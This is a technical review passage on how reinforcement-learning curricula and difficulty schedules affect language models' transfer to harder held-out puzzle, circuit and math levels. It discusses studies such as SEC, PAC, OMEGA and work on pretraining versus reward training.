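Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 2×2 Rubik's Cube, where difficulty is set by scramble depth, the number of random turns applied to the solved cube. They trained the model at one depth and tested it on deeper scrambles. The figures below are percentages solved, with the training depth in bold and a dash where no score was reported. The base model's scores and the bold figures come from the main results, and the rest come from a separate test of generalisation.

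| Trained on | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| 1 turn | **100** | 33 | 31 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 turns | – | **96** | 43 | 35 | 19 |
| 3 turns | – | – | **90** | 58 | 45 |

The policy trained on single-turn scrambles solved 31% of three-turn scrambles, compared with 4% for the base model, so training at the easiest depth clearly helped with harder ones. The base model has no score at four or five turns, but it solved only 4% at both two and three turns and probably would not have done much better on deeper scrambles. The 58% and 45% in the bottom row are therefore probably large gains.

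Policies trained on more turns also transferred better. When tested one turn beyond their training level, policies trained on one, two and three turns succeeded 33%, 43% and 58% of the time. At two turns beyond, they succeeded 31%, 35% and 45% of the time. So even within one puzzle, the distance from the training level is not enough to predict the score.

The scores still fall much faster than they would if every turn used the same skill with the same reliability. Under the pⁿ model, a policy that solves 90% of three-turn scrambles gets each turn right about 96.5% of the time, so it would solve 87% of four-turn scrambles and 84% of five-turn scrambles. The real policy solved 58% and 45%, even though it had room to recover from mistakes if the test kept the training limit of 25 turns per game.

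One likely reason is that a deeper scramble requires a good first move from a kind of position that training may never have included. After a correct first turn, a four-turn scramble becomes a three-turn one, which the policy usually solves. If all its wins come this way, the policy reaches a three-turn position in about 64% of games (58% divided by 90%).

Memorisation could explain much of the high scores at the training depth. If the possible moves are the twelve quarter turns of a cube's six faces, there are at most 12³ = 1,728 three-turn scrambles, and many of them lead to the same position. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 demonstration games per task, enough to cover most of these scrambles. There are up to 20,736 four-turn scrambles and 248,832 five-turn ones, so success at those depths is harder to explain by memorised positions, although the policy can still use memorised moves once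 it reaches a familiar position. Some deep scrambles may also be easier than their depth suggests if the generator lets one turn undo another.

Wang and colleagues' method, SCOUT, first trains a very small neural network on the puzzle by reinforcement learning. The language model learns to copy that network's games, then trains on rewards of its own. On three-turn scrambles, copying alone brought the model to 89%, and the reward training added one point. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the copied games reached only 14%. The results at four and five turns come from the whole procedure, so they can't show how much of the transfer came from the language model's own reward training, because the model that had only copied games has no scores at those depths.

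The grid also has no scores for scrambles shallower than the training depth. A policy that solves a three-turn scramble passes through positions one and two turns from the solution, so it practises easier positions during training. This is a reason to expect good scores on shallower scrambles.

### Tighter targets for the same circuits

Researchers can also make a task harder without changing the number of available steps. In *SLIC*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to adjust the components of amplifier circuits. The policy reads a description of a circuit and proposes changes, such as making a transistor's channel 50% longer, and a simulator measures the new design. The policy has eight rounds to meet targets for gain, power use, bandwidth and phase margin (a measure of stability), with a tolerance of 5%.

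The benchmark's STANDARD and HARD versions use the same 35 circuit layouts for training, six held-out layouts and ranges of component sizes, but differ in their starting designs and targets. On the held-out layouts, sampled designs met all the targets roughly ten times less often in HARD (0.18% to 0.40%) than in STANDARD (2.3% to 3.4%). About half of the starting designs worked in HARD, compared with 70% in STANDARD. This difference seems to matter less than the change in targets, since success rates on HARD were similar for working and non-working starting designs. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rates were similar partly because they tried to balance difficulty, and non-working designs tended to get less demanding targets.

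The main policy was Qwen3.5-4B, trained first to imitate examples from a larger model and then with GRPO on STANDARD tasks. In each training round, the simulator scored eight proposed changes, and a randomly chosen valid one became the starting point for the next round. The policy solved 87.1% of STANDARD tasks on familiar layouts and 70.6% on held-out ones, compared with 2.3% and 4.4% for the base model.

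Xu and colleagues then compared policies trained on STANDARD with policies trained on HARD by testing both on HARD tasks. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved.

| Training | Familiar layouts | Held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| STANDARD | 57.9 | 53.9 |
| STANDARD, skipping uninformative groups | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| HARD | 58.0 | 50.3 |
| HARD, with gain rewarded first | 63.5 | 56.5 |

The first and third rows are the most comparable because both policies used the same basic training method. Training on the harder targets gave no advantage on familiar layouts, and the policy trained on STANDARD did slightly better on held-out ones. The policy trained on easier targets therefore did about as well as one trained on the harder targets, which is stronger evidence of transfer than a gain over the base model would be.

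The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the HARD training set contains 4,480 tasks and the STANDARD set 6,632, so the HARD policy had less variety to learn from. The reported variation comes from repeated tests of the same trained policies, so another training run could shift the scores by more than the 3.6-point gap on held-out layouts. The model trained only to copy examples has no score on HARD, so the contribution of reward training to the HARD scores is unknown. That model solved 26.5% of STANDARD tasks on familiar layouts. If it did no better on HARD, reward training on STANDARD added at least 31 points on HARD.

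Xu and colleagues changed the reward to give no credit for the easier specifications until the gain is within 5% of its target. This raised the HARD-trained policy's score by 5.5 points on familiar layouts and 6.2 on held-out ones, but had no clear benefit when training on STANDARD. HARD's tighter targets make success rarer, and they may also favour fixing the gain first, because starting designs fall further short of the required gain. Even with the new reward, the highest score on held-out layouts came from the policy trained on STANDARD with uninformative groups skipped.

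There are no reported STANDARD scores for policies trained on HARD, so the experiment gives evidence about transfer from easier to harder targets, but not from harder to easier ones.

### Changes that no single setting controls

Games and simulators allow more exact control over difficulty than most collections of existing problems. Researchers can change the difficulty while keeping the rules and scoring fixed, and can easily guarantee that a level was absent from the reward training. In the cube experiment, only the number of scrambling turns differs between columns, so a drop along a row can't come from a new topic or a different kind of answer.

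Circuit size can be a poor measure of task difficulty. Among Xu and colleagues' held-out circuits, the one with the fewest transistors was among the hardest. Its STANDARD targets required large improvements in bandwidth and power use, and the main policy met them in only 15.8% of tasks. For the circuit with the most adjustable parameters (40), the policy succeeded in 85.8% of STANDARD tasks but only 53.3% of HARD tasks, which required a much larger improvement in gain.

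Many differences between tasks have no natural order. Jiang and colleagues also trained policies in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and left out two types of chore. The base model found heating an object and cooling one about equally hard, with success rates of 44.8% and 42.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of chores that included heating but not cooling raised the heating score to 86.6% and the cooling score to only 58.1%. Meta-RL raised the scores to 89.5% and 81.0%. A difficulty scale based on the base model's success would rate the two chores as about equally difficult and would not reflect the difference in transfer. Results on deeper scrambles or tighter targets are therefore weak evidence about how a policy will handle a new kind of task, even one that is no harder.

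Outside a controlled generator, novelty and difficulty often change together. Xu and colleagues moved their STANDARD-trained policy from a public transistor model to a commercial manufacturing process and kept the same circuits and targets. Success fell from 86.9% to 55.8% on familiar layouts and from 70.6% to 49.9% on held-out ones. The transistors behaved differently, and the old targets may have become harder to meet at the same time. Separating these causes would require targets matched in difficulty across the two processes.

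## Experiments with language models on generated problems, with the hardest level left out

With language models, researchers have mostly used puzzle generators to compare training schedules, which set the proportions and order of the difficulty levels. They leave the hardest level out of training and test on it. Parashar and colleagues, whose Countdown scores filled the grid in the first section, compared many schedules by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on four levels and testing them on a fifth. The left-out levels were six-number puzzles in Countdown, eight-step plans in Blocksworld and level 5 in MATH, which is a collection of existing problems rather than a generator. They averaged the scores over three random seeds.

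### Schedules over four training levels

A uniform mix draws each training level a quarter of the time from start to finish. A fixed curriculum trains on the easiest level alone, then on the next level alone, and so on. Parashar and colleagues added two schedules that change the proportions gradually. Their cosine schedule starts with half its tasks from the easiest level, a third from the second, a sixth from the third and none from the hardest, then slides smoothly to the reverse proportions. Their Gaussian schedule places the four levels at positions 0 to 3 on a line and moves a point x along it. At update t out of T, the probability of drawing level k is

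$$P(k) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(x_t - k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = 3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\beta}$$

A small σ concentrates training on the level nearest the point, and a β below 1 moves the point quickly past the easy levels. With β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, about 88% of the first tasks come from the easiest level. A quarter of the way through training, less than 1% of tasks come from that level and nearly all come from the two middle levels. By the end, 88% come from the hardest training level.

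The comparison also includes an adaptive schedule, the self-evolving curriculum (SEC), from *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025). These are the percentages solved at the left-out level:

| Training | Countdown, Qwen | Countdown, Llama | Blocksworld, Qwen | Blocksworld, Llama | MATH, Qwen | MATH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 13.6 |
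| Fourth level only | 6.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.3 |
| Uniform mix | 9.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 25.7 | 10.2 |
| Fixed curriculum | 12.6 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 12.5 |
| SEC | 9.5 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 16.6 | 26.1 | 14.1 |
| Cosine | 6.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 15.8 |
| Gaussian, best of three settings | 19.2 | 24.3 | 7.3 | 17.6 | 27.6 | 14.5 |
| The test level itself | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 7.6 |

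On Countdown, Qwen's score rose from 0.1% before training to 9.2% with a uniform mix, 12.6% with the fixed curriculum and 19.2% with the best Gaussian schedule. Training on six-number puzzles gave only 5.3%, less than with the uniform mix, which never included them, probably because the base model solved almost none of them.

Performance on Blocksworld was harder to improve. With reward training, Qwen never got above 7.3% on eight-step plans, and it scored zero after three of the seven kinds of training. When Parashar and colleagues trained the models to imitate correct solutions instead, Qwen solved 16.5% of the eight-step plans and Llama 37.8%, about twice their best scores from reward training. On six-number Countdown puzzles, both models scored 0.0% after imitation training. The suggested reason for the difference is that most Blocksworld problems involve fewer than four blocks, so the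 training and test tasks look much alike, while Countdown puzzles vary more.

Differences of a few points in these results mean little, because some of the results appear in the paper with two different values. Qwen's uniform mix on Blocksworld appears as both 2.6% and 5.3%, and its Gaussian schedule on Countdown as both 19.2% and 14.2%.

### The same tasks in a different order

The cosine schedule and the uniform mix both draw 3,200 tasks from each level. They differ only in when those tasks appear, so comparing them isolates the effect of order.

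On Blocksworld, Llama trained with the uniform mix solved all tasks requiring one or two steps, 94.1% of four-step tasks and 38.9% of six-step tasks. With the cosine schedule, it solved all the one-step tasks and none of the longer ones, even though three quarters of its training tasks required more than one step. Parashar and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting on the easiest tasks, where the policy only has to choose one correct action out of four. A policy that gives only one-action answers will fail every longer task, leaving GRPO no correct answers to reinforce. This would explain why training on longer tasks later didn't fix the problem.

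On MATH, the cosine schedule gave both models their best scores. The base models solved some problems at every MATH level (Qwen solved 17.6% at level 4), so the harder levels could provide a useful signal from the start. This seems to make spending longer on easy tasks much less risky.

The three Gaussian settings also differ in how long they stay on easy tasks. With β = 0.25 and σ = 0.75, the schedule moves to harder tasks early and mixes neighbouring levels. With β = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, it moves more slowly, and the model trains on nearly one level at a time. For Llama and a third model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, the first setting was the best of the three on both puzzles and the second was the worst. On Countdown, Llama scored 24.3% with the first and 0.0% with the second. This fits Huang and colleagues' theory, in which learning extends to harder levels when the next level begins to give a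 signal before the previous one is exhausted.

The smaller Qwen model is the exception. Its 19.2% on Countdown came from the middle setting (β = 0.5, σ = 0.5), which scored 0.7% on Blocksworld. The early-moving setting scored 7.3% on both. A schedule chosen on one puzzle can therefore do badly on another, even with the same model.

### Which levels the policy needs

Parashar and colleagues also varied which difficulty levels they included in a uniform training mix. On Countdown, Qwen solved 6.5% of six-number puzzles after training on five-number puzzles alone. Adding four-number puzzles raised this to 8.8%, and then adding three-number puzzles raised it to 9.5%. Adding two-number puzzles did not raise it further (9.2%).

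On Blocksworld, the easiest level was essential. Training on six-step plans alone left Qwen at 0.0% on every level. After training on two-, four- and six-step plans, it scored 55.5% on two-step plans and 15.5% on four-step plans, but still 0.0% on six-step plans. Adding one-step plans to the mix raised those scores to 100%, 83.3% and 21.1%, and produced the first successes on eight-step plans. Since every run had the same total number of samples, the policy improved on longer plans despite training on fewer samples of them.

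The same runs also test transfer from hard to easy. As the grid in the first section showed, training only on five-number Countdown puzzles raised Qwen's three-number score to 43.9% but lowered its two-number score from 16.0% to 0.0%. When training also included three- and four-number puzzles, the policy solved 62.5% of two-number puzzles without having trained on any. Perhaps the policy trained only on five numbers had learned to write long expressions for every puzzle, a habit that training on three-number puzzles would discourage. The effect also varied by model. Training on five numbers alone lowered Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct's two-number score from 24.0% to 1.6% but raised Llama's from 37.1% to 40.5%.

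One result goes against the general case for training on easy tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, trained only on six-step Blocksworld plans, solved 48.3% of eight-step plans, compared with 23.2% under its best schedule. This training also improved its results on every easier level, including from 7.1% to 86.9% on four-step plans and from 1.0% to 50.0% on one-step plans. Before training, Qwen and Llama each solved 1.0% of six-step plans, but training only on those plans reduced Llama's success rate to zero on every level.

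A base success rate near 1% thus seems borderline. Training only on difficult tasks can improve the policy more than training on a mix if enough early attempts succeed, but otherwise the policy learns nothing. Including easy tasks makes that failure less likely but leaves less practice on difficult ones.

### Schedules that adapt to the policy

The schedules above are set in advance. Chen and colleagues designed SEC to choose levels according to how much the policy seems able to learn from them. SEC treats each level as an arm of a multi-armed bandit, which is a problem of repeatedly choosing among options whose payoffs are unknown. The payoff of a level is the average size of the GRPO advantages, ignoring their sign, in the latest batch. For a task with success rate p and a reward of 0 or 1, this is

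$$\mathbb{E}|A| = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The payoff is 1 when the policy solves a task 50% of the time, 0.6 at 10%, 0.2 at 1%, and zero when the policy always or never succeeds. SEC keeps a running average of the payoff for each level and draws levels with higher averages more often.

The experiments used three types of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, an open collection of problem generators. In Countdown, the policy trained on puzzles with three, four and five numbers and was tested on puzzles with six. In Zebra puzzles, the policy uses clues to match properties to entities such as houses, with levels ranging from three to six entities. In ARC-1D, a one-dimensional version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the policy infers a rule from three examples of transformed strings. The training strings had 10, 20 or 30 characters, and the test strings had 40. Each level had 10,000 training puzzles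 and 200 test puzzles.

These are Chen and colleagues' percentages at the left-out level for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Puzzle and model | Random mix | Easy-to-hard order | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 47.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Countdown, 7B | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| Zebra, 3B | 28.5 | 32.9 | 34.5 |
| Zebra, 7B | 32.1 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| ARC-1D, 3B | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| ARC-1D, 7B | 43.6 | 42.8 | 41.8 |

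SEC beat the random mix by about 6 or 7 points on all three puzzles with the smaller model, but only on Zebra puzzles with the larger one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a schedule helps a stronger model less because it can already handle the harder problems. A strict easy-to-hard order lowered Countdown scores by 12 to 16 points, and in a separate test, training in hard-to-easy order transferred very little to the left-out level. The training algorithm mattered more than any of these choices. When PPO replaced GRPO on Countdown, the 3B model's score with a random mix fell from 47.9% to 15.9%, and SEC raised it only to 22.4%.

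The scores come from each run's best checkpoint (saved version of the model), so they can hide a later decline. When Chen and colleagues trained the 3B model on all three puzzles together, its Countdown score collapsed partway through training with a random mix but stayed steady with SEC. The best-checkpoint scores were still close, at 41.8% and 42.8%.

A level can also get SEC's highest possible payoff when the policy solves no problems and is still learning to format its answers. In the puzzle experiments, a wrong answer in the right format received a reward of 0.1. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong but well formatted and the other half receive 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been correct.

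### Adding a signal for progress

Large advantages don't guarantee improvement, so *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a schedule that also tracks whether rewards are rising. It fits a straight line to each level's average reward over the last 16 updates, then multiplies a payoff like SEC's by 1 plus the slope of that line, scaled relative to the other levels' slopes. It also estimates how uncertain each payoff is, so that it keeps trying levels it has rarely sampled.

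Yu and colleagues reused the three puzzles from the SEC experiments, training on three levels of each and testing on the fourth. They trained a single policy on all nine combinations of puzzle and training level for 500 updates. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average score on the three left-out levels was 25.5% with random sampling, 26.7% with SEC and 30.2% with PAC. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so PAC's lead over random sampling is fairly secure, but SEC's could be noise. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 33.1%, 34.0% and 36.9%, in the same order.

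Training a separate 3B policy for each puzzle gave 35.8%, a bigger gain over random sampling than any schedule produced. If each of those policies also trained for 500 updates, it had about three times as much practice on its puzzle. The amount of relevant practice may therefore matter more here than the schedule.

Scores at each level help explain what the schedules changed. They are percentages for the 3B model, averaged over the three puzzles. DUMP is another schedule based on the size of the advantages.

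| Schedule | Simple | Medium | Hard | Left-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.7 | 47.9 | 40.9 | 25.5 |
| SEC | 64.3 | 48.8 | 41.3 | 26.7 |
| DUMP | 73.2 | 55.8 | 41.2 | 25.5 |
| PAC | 73.4 | 55.2 | 46.6 | 30.2 |

DUMP raised scores on the two easier levels by 8 to 10 points over random sampling but did not improve the score on the left-out level. PAC raised the score on the hardest training level by 5.7 points and on the left-out level by 4.7. Under all four schedules, the left-out score was between 62% and 65% of the score on the hardest training level. PAC's policy was better at hard puzzles in general, but its score fell by about the same proportion as the others' between those two levels.

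### A smaller step: Knights and Knaves

In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver works out from the characters' statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Yu and colleagues trained models on puzzles with three, four and five characters, mixed with mathematics and programming tasks, and tested them on 100 puzzles with six. Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.0% of the test puzzles after training with random sampling, 88.8% after training with PAC and 93.1% after training on Knights and Knaves alone. Qwen2.5-32B solved 92.3% even with random sampling.

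These scores are far higher than those for the other puzzles, and a likely reason is that the step up from training is smaller. A sixth character doubles the number of possible answers from 32 to 64. The Countdown test also goes one level beyond training, but there a sixth number can multiply the sequences to consider by as much as 90, because the player first picks one of 15 pairs and combines it in one of up to six ways, which leaves a five-number puzzle. Many of those sequences are equivalent and a good player ignores most of them, but the increase is still much larger than a doubling.

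PAC outperformed random sampling, but it also practiced more on the Knights and Knaves puzzles. They made up about 60% of its tasks for 150 updates after the opening phase, then fell to about a quarter. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to the progress signal, and argue that a schedule based only on advantages would have stayed on the puzzles too long. But in their own measurements, the average size of the advantages on these puzzles fell from about 0.6 to 0.15, well below the 0.33 for mathematics, so the advantages alone would have moved training elsewhere.

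SEC scored 85.1% in this experiment, close to PAC. However, its scores on all five tests are identical to those of PAC without the progress signal, even though the two methods select tasks by different rules. One set of scores may be a copy of the other, so the comparison between PAC and SEC is less reliable than the one between PAC and random sampling.

### Gains that fade with complexity

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 40 problem generators to test a wider range of mathematics. Each generator has its own measure of complexity, such as the number of digits in the answer or corners in a polygon. For each family of problems, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at levels 1 and 2, then tested it on new problems at those levels and above. They set the boundary between the training levels and the harder ones so that the base model solved less than half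 of the training problems, which left room for improvement.

Training generally helped at the harder levels, but by less than at the trained ones, and the gains varied greatly by problem family. On Zebra logic puzzles, the base model scored 30%, and training added 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points at the harder ones. On geometry, the base model scored under 15%, and training added 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 at the harder ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that the base model had seen too little geometry in pretraining to discover good methods from reward alone.

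The gains fade at harder levels when the task is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Difficulty here depends on the number of digits in the answer. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised the score at level 3 from 6% to 10% but left level 5 at 3%. Sun and colleagues then trained on levels 1 to 4, which put level 5 just one step beyond training, and the score there was still 3%. Distance from the training range therefore can't be the whole explanation. If the policy had become more reliable at each step of the calculation, its score at level 5 should probably have risen. Perhaps the few level 5 problems it solved were unusually easy, or it solved them by luck.

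Sun and colleagues also tested two changes that a complexity setting does not capture. In one, they trained a policy on two separate skills and tested it on problems that needed both. Training raised the score on one skill by nearly 70 points, but most gains on the combined problems were about 6 points or less. In the other, they changed the problems so that the method learned in training became useless or very slow. Scores on these stayed near zero in most problem families. On the changed problems about the rank of a matrix, the base model scored 70%, and training lowered this by 30 points. Training can thus improve a policy on longer versions of a problem while making it worse at versions that need a different approach.

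### Comparing steps, starting scores and gains

The studies that report a score before training can go side by side. Gains are in percentage points at the left-out level.

| Problem and source | Trained on | Tested on | Score before | Gain from a plain mix | Gain from the best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen 1.5B (Parashar and colleagues) | 2–5 numbers | 6 numbers | 0.1 | 9.1 | 19.1 |
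| Blocksworld, Qwen 1.5B (Parashar and colleagues) | 1–6 steps | 8 steps | 0.0 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| Zebra Logic, Qwen 7B (Sun and colleagues) | Levels 1–2 | Above level 2 | About 30 | 53 | – |
| Geometry, Qwen 7B (Sun and colleagues) | Levels 1–2 | Above level 2 | Under 15 | 8 | – |
| Common divisors, Qwen 7B (Sun and colleagues) | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | 6 | 4 | – |
| Common divisors, Qwen 7B (Sun and colleagues) | Levels 1–4 | Level 5 | 3 | 0 | – |

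The starting score does not predict the gain. Countdown began near zero and gained 9 points from a plain mix, while common divisors began at 6% and gained 4 points. Sun and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship between starting score and gain across their problem families. Step size doesn't predict the gain either, as long as "one level" can mean anything from one more character to two more moves. How well the policy learned the trained levels may be a better predictor. After training, the Zebra policy solved about 91% of problems at those levels, while the geometry policy solved less than half, which left many more errors to accumulate on harder problems.

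Scores on the same type of problem can also differ widely between experiments. With an evenly mixed training set, Parashar and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct solved less than 10% of six-number Countdown puzzles, while Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B solved 47.9%. The models are closely related, but only the first was instruction-tuned. Parashar and colleagues also trained just a small set of added parameters, Chen and colleagues picked the best checkpoint, and the generators may have produced different puzzles. A gain of 9 points is therefore specific to one training setup, and a longer run might have produced a much larger gain.

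### Why a schedule helps in one task and fails in another

A schedule can raise the score on the left-out level by making the policy better at the trained levels or by helping more of its skill carry over. The score on the hardest trained level helps to tell these two effects apart. For PAC, the two scores rose together, which suggests that the policy got better at the trained levels. Qwen's results on Countdown look similar. The best Gaussian schedule raised the score on five-number problems, the hardest trained level, from 18.1% to 41.0%, and the score on the left-out six-number problems from 9.2% to 19.2%. The six-number score therefore stayed at about half the five-number score.

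Llama's Countdown results are different. With a uniform mix, it solved 47.9% of five-number puzzles and 2.7% of six-number ones. With the best Gaussian schedule, it solved 46.5% and 24.3%. The schedule seems to have changed what the policy learned, since the two policies scored almost the same at the hardest trained level but differed ninefold one level up. Parashar and colleagues don't explain this, and the result needs replication because several values elsewhere in the paper conflict. If it holds, a good score on five numbers can come from a method that works for any number of inputs or from one that fails at six, and the training reward doesn't distinguish between them.

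The evidence that adaptive schedules outperform fixed ones is mixed. They should have an advantage, because a level that suits the policy early in training can become too easy later, as Zeng and colleagues showed with list sorting. In Parashar and colleagues' experiments, SEC did far better than a uniform mix for Llama on Countdown, 18.5% against 2.7%, but about the same for the smaller Qwen, 9.5% against 9.2%. The best of three fixed Gaussian schedules beat SEC in all six combinations of model and task. However, Parashar and colleagues ran SEC with the settings its designers had used on other models, and they note that it needs careful tuning.

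They also object to SEC's target. SEC favours tasks that the policy solves half the time and moves on as the policy improves, but a policy that gets a basic step right half the time will rarely complete a long task. In the model from the theory section, where every step must be correct, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises success on a 20-step task from 12% to 82%. SEC's payoff for single-step tasks falls from 0.6 to 0.2 over the same range, so the schedule moves away from easy tasks while practising them could still greatly improve performance on hard ones.

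## Experiments that control what the model knew before reward training

In the experiments so far, the left-out levels were absent only from the reward training, and outsiders don't know exactly what the Qwen and Llama models' pretraining text contained. If a policy trained on five-number Countdown puzzles then solves six-number ones, it may have learned a method that extends to longer puzzles. It may instead have learned to solve six-number puzzles in pretraining. Or perhaps the base model could already solve a few of them once in a thousand attempts, and reward training raised that rate, an effect researchers call sharpening.

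A model's score on the left-out level doesn't show whether reward training taught it to solve those problems or whether it already could. The most direct way to find out is to pretrain a model from scratch on problems of known difficulty. Another way, which takes less compute, is to give the base model many attempts at each problem and see which ones it can already solve.

### Pretraining on known levels

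Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, took the first approach. They generated arithmetic problems about zoos, schools or film festivals. Each problem defines some quantities in terms of others, and its difficulty is the number of operations needed to reach the answer. They trained models with 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 10 billion tokens of worked problems with 2 to 10 operations. The models could then solve nearly all new problems in that range within 128 attempts. They solved some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20.

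Zhang and colleagues next ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the final number and every required intermediate quantity were correct.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. This is weak evidence about the limits of reward training, because pass@128 was already near its ceiling. Harder problems left room to improve, and training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and at 15 to 20. The largest gains reached 42 percentage points. The 15 to 20 range is an unusually clean test of a harder held-out level, because neither pretraining nor reward training included problems that long.

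Reward rose substantially when the model trained on problems with 9–12 or 11–14 operations. It levelled off early on problems with 7–10 operations, which the model had largely mastered, and on those with 17–20, which it almost never solved. Training on the hardest test range was therefore less useful than training on easier problems, as with Countdown.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward training adds ability only at the model's "edge of competence", and only if pretraining has left room for improvement. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within a larger number, and measuring again as the model improves. Such problems can produce groups with both correct and incorrect answers, which GRPO requires. The edge moves outward when a trainer samples more answers per problem, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. It is also gradual, since the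 models' improvement at predicting correct solutions faded smoothly with distance from the training range.

### How much pretraining has to supply

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the reward training at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of pretraining text that came from problems with 7 to 10 operations (8 to 10 in the paper's list of data mixtures). At a 20% share, reward training raised pass@128 at 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. A larger share produced a better final model but a smaller gain from reward training, because the base model was already better. With almost no such problems in pretraining, reward barely rose. The size of the gain on a held-out level is therefore a poor way to judge which policy is best there.

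The model also needs some familiarity with the setting. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting, such as zoos, and added only two-operation problems from a second setting. Reward training then used both settings at every length. When the second setting made up at most 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to learn it. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve its problems with up to 20 operations. This shows how little prior exposure can make hard problems learnable, but it doesn't test a held-out level, because reward training included problems of these lengths.

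Zhang and colleagues also compared reward training with more pretraining, in which the model imitates worked solutions, on the same 11-to-14-operation problems and with total compute held equal. Using most of the compute for pretraining gave the best pass@1 at 11 to 14 operations, while using most of it for reward training gave the best pass@1 at 15 to 20, beyond the range practised.

### Transfer between kinds of causal question

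Researchers can't control pretraining this closely with models of ordinary size, but they can compare models that start with different levels of skill. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, which of them influence which, and all the probabilities involved. The model has to calculate a probability to within 0.01.

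The first measure of difficulty is the type of question. An association question asks how likely one variable is to be true after someone observes another. An intervention question asks the same after someone forces the other variable to a value. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened under a different setting, given what was actually observed. Intervention questions are easier than association questions here because an observation requires reasoning backwards to its possible causes and a forced setting doesn't. Association is usually considered the easiest of the three.

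The second measure is the number of variables that affect the answer. It goes up to 10 for the first two types and up to 30 for counterfactuals, which involve a second, hypothetical copy of the graph. The counts can't be compared across question types. Training covered the full range of sizes, so a large graph in the test is a held-out item, while a question type absent from training is a held-out level.

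Lu and colleagues trained each model on one question type and tested it on all three. They compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to give the correct probabilities without reasoning first.

- On the question type used in training, RLVR beat supervised fine-tuning for association and intervention with the 7B and 32B models. It did worse with the 3B model, and worse on counterfactuals at every size.
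- On question types left out of training, RLVR did better with the 7B and 32B models but not with the 3B model.
- The 7B and 32B models trained with RLVR tended to do better on questions with many relevant variables, and the fine-tuned ones on questions with few.

Lu and colleagues attribute this pattern to initial competence. Before RLVR, the 3B model tried to sum over the possible values of the other variables but rarely succeeded. Afterward, it mostly stopped calculating and guessed. The larger models learned to remove one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one huge sum, and they made fewer mistakes such as treating an intervention as an observation. On counterfactuals, the models that Lu and colleagues inspected never tried the standard method, and describing it in the prompt made little difference.

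A 3B model differs from a 32B model in more than its starting score, so size could explain part of the pattern. The counterfactual results are better evidence that initial competence matters, because the same 32B model did well with RLVR on one question type and badly on another. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also overstates the effect of reward, because some of RLVR's lead came from letting the model reason. On association and intervention questions, the 32B model scored higher when it reasoned without extra training than when it was fine-tuned to answer directly.

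### The case for sharpening

If reward training works only where the model already has some success, it may add no ability and only make existing solutions more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for this view by comparing base models with their reward-trained versions at different numbers of attempts per problem. Most of the mathematics models had trained on GSM8K and MATH, and the tests included harder contest problems.

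The reward-trained models scored higher with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

A made-up benchmark of two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. Average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%, because the trained model never solves the second problem.

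Correct answers can come from faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the solutions to very hard problems by hand. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the reward-trained model's solutions. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, performed similarly. But training on solutions written by a stronger model did increase the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts.

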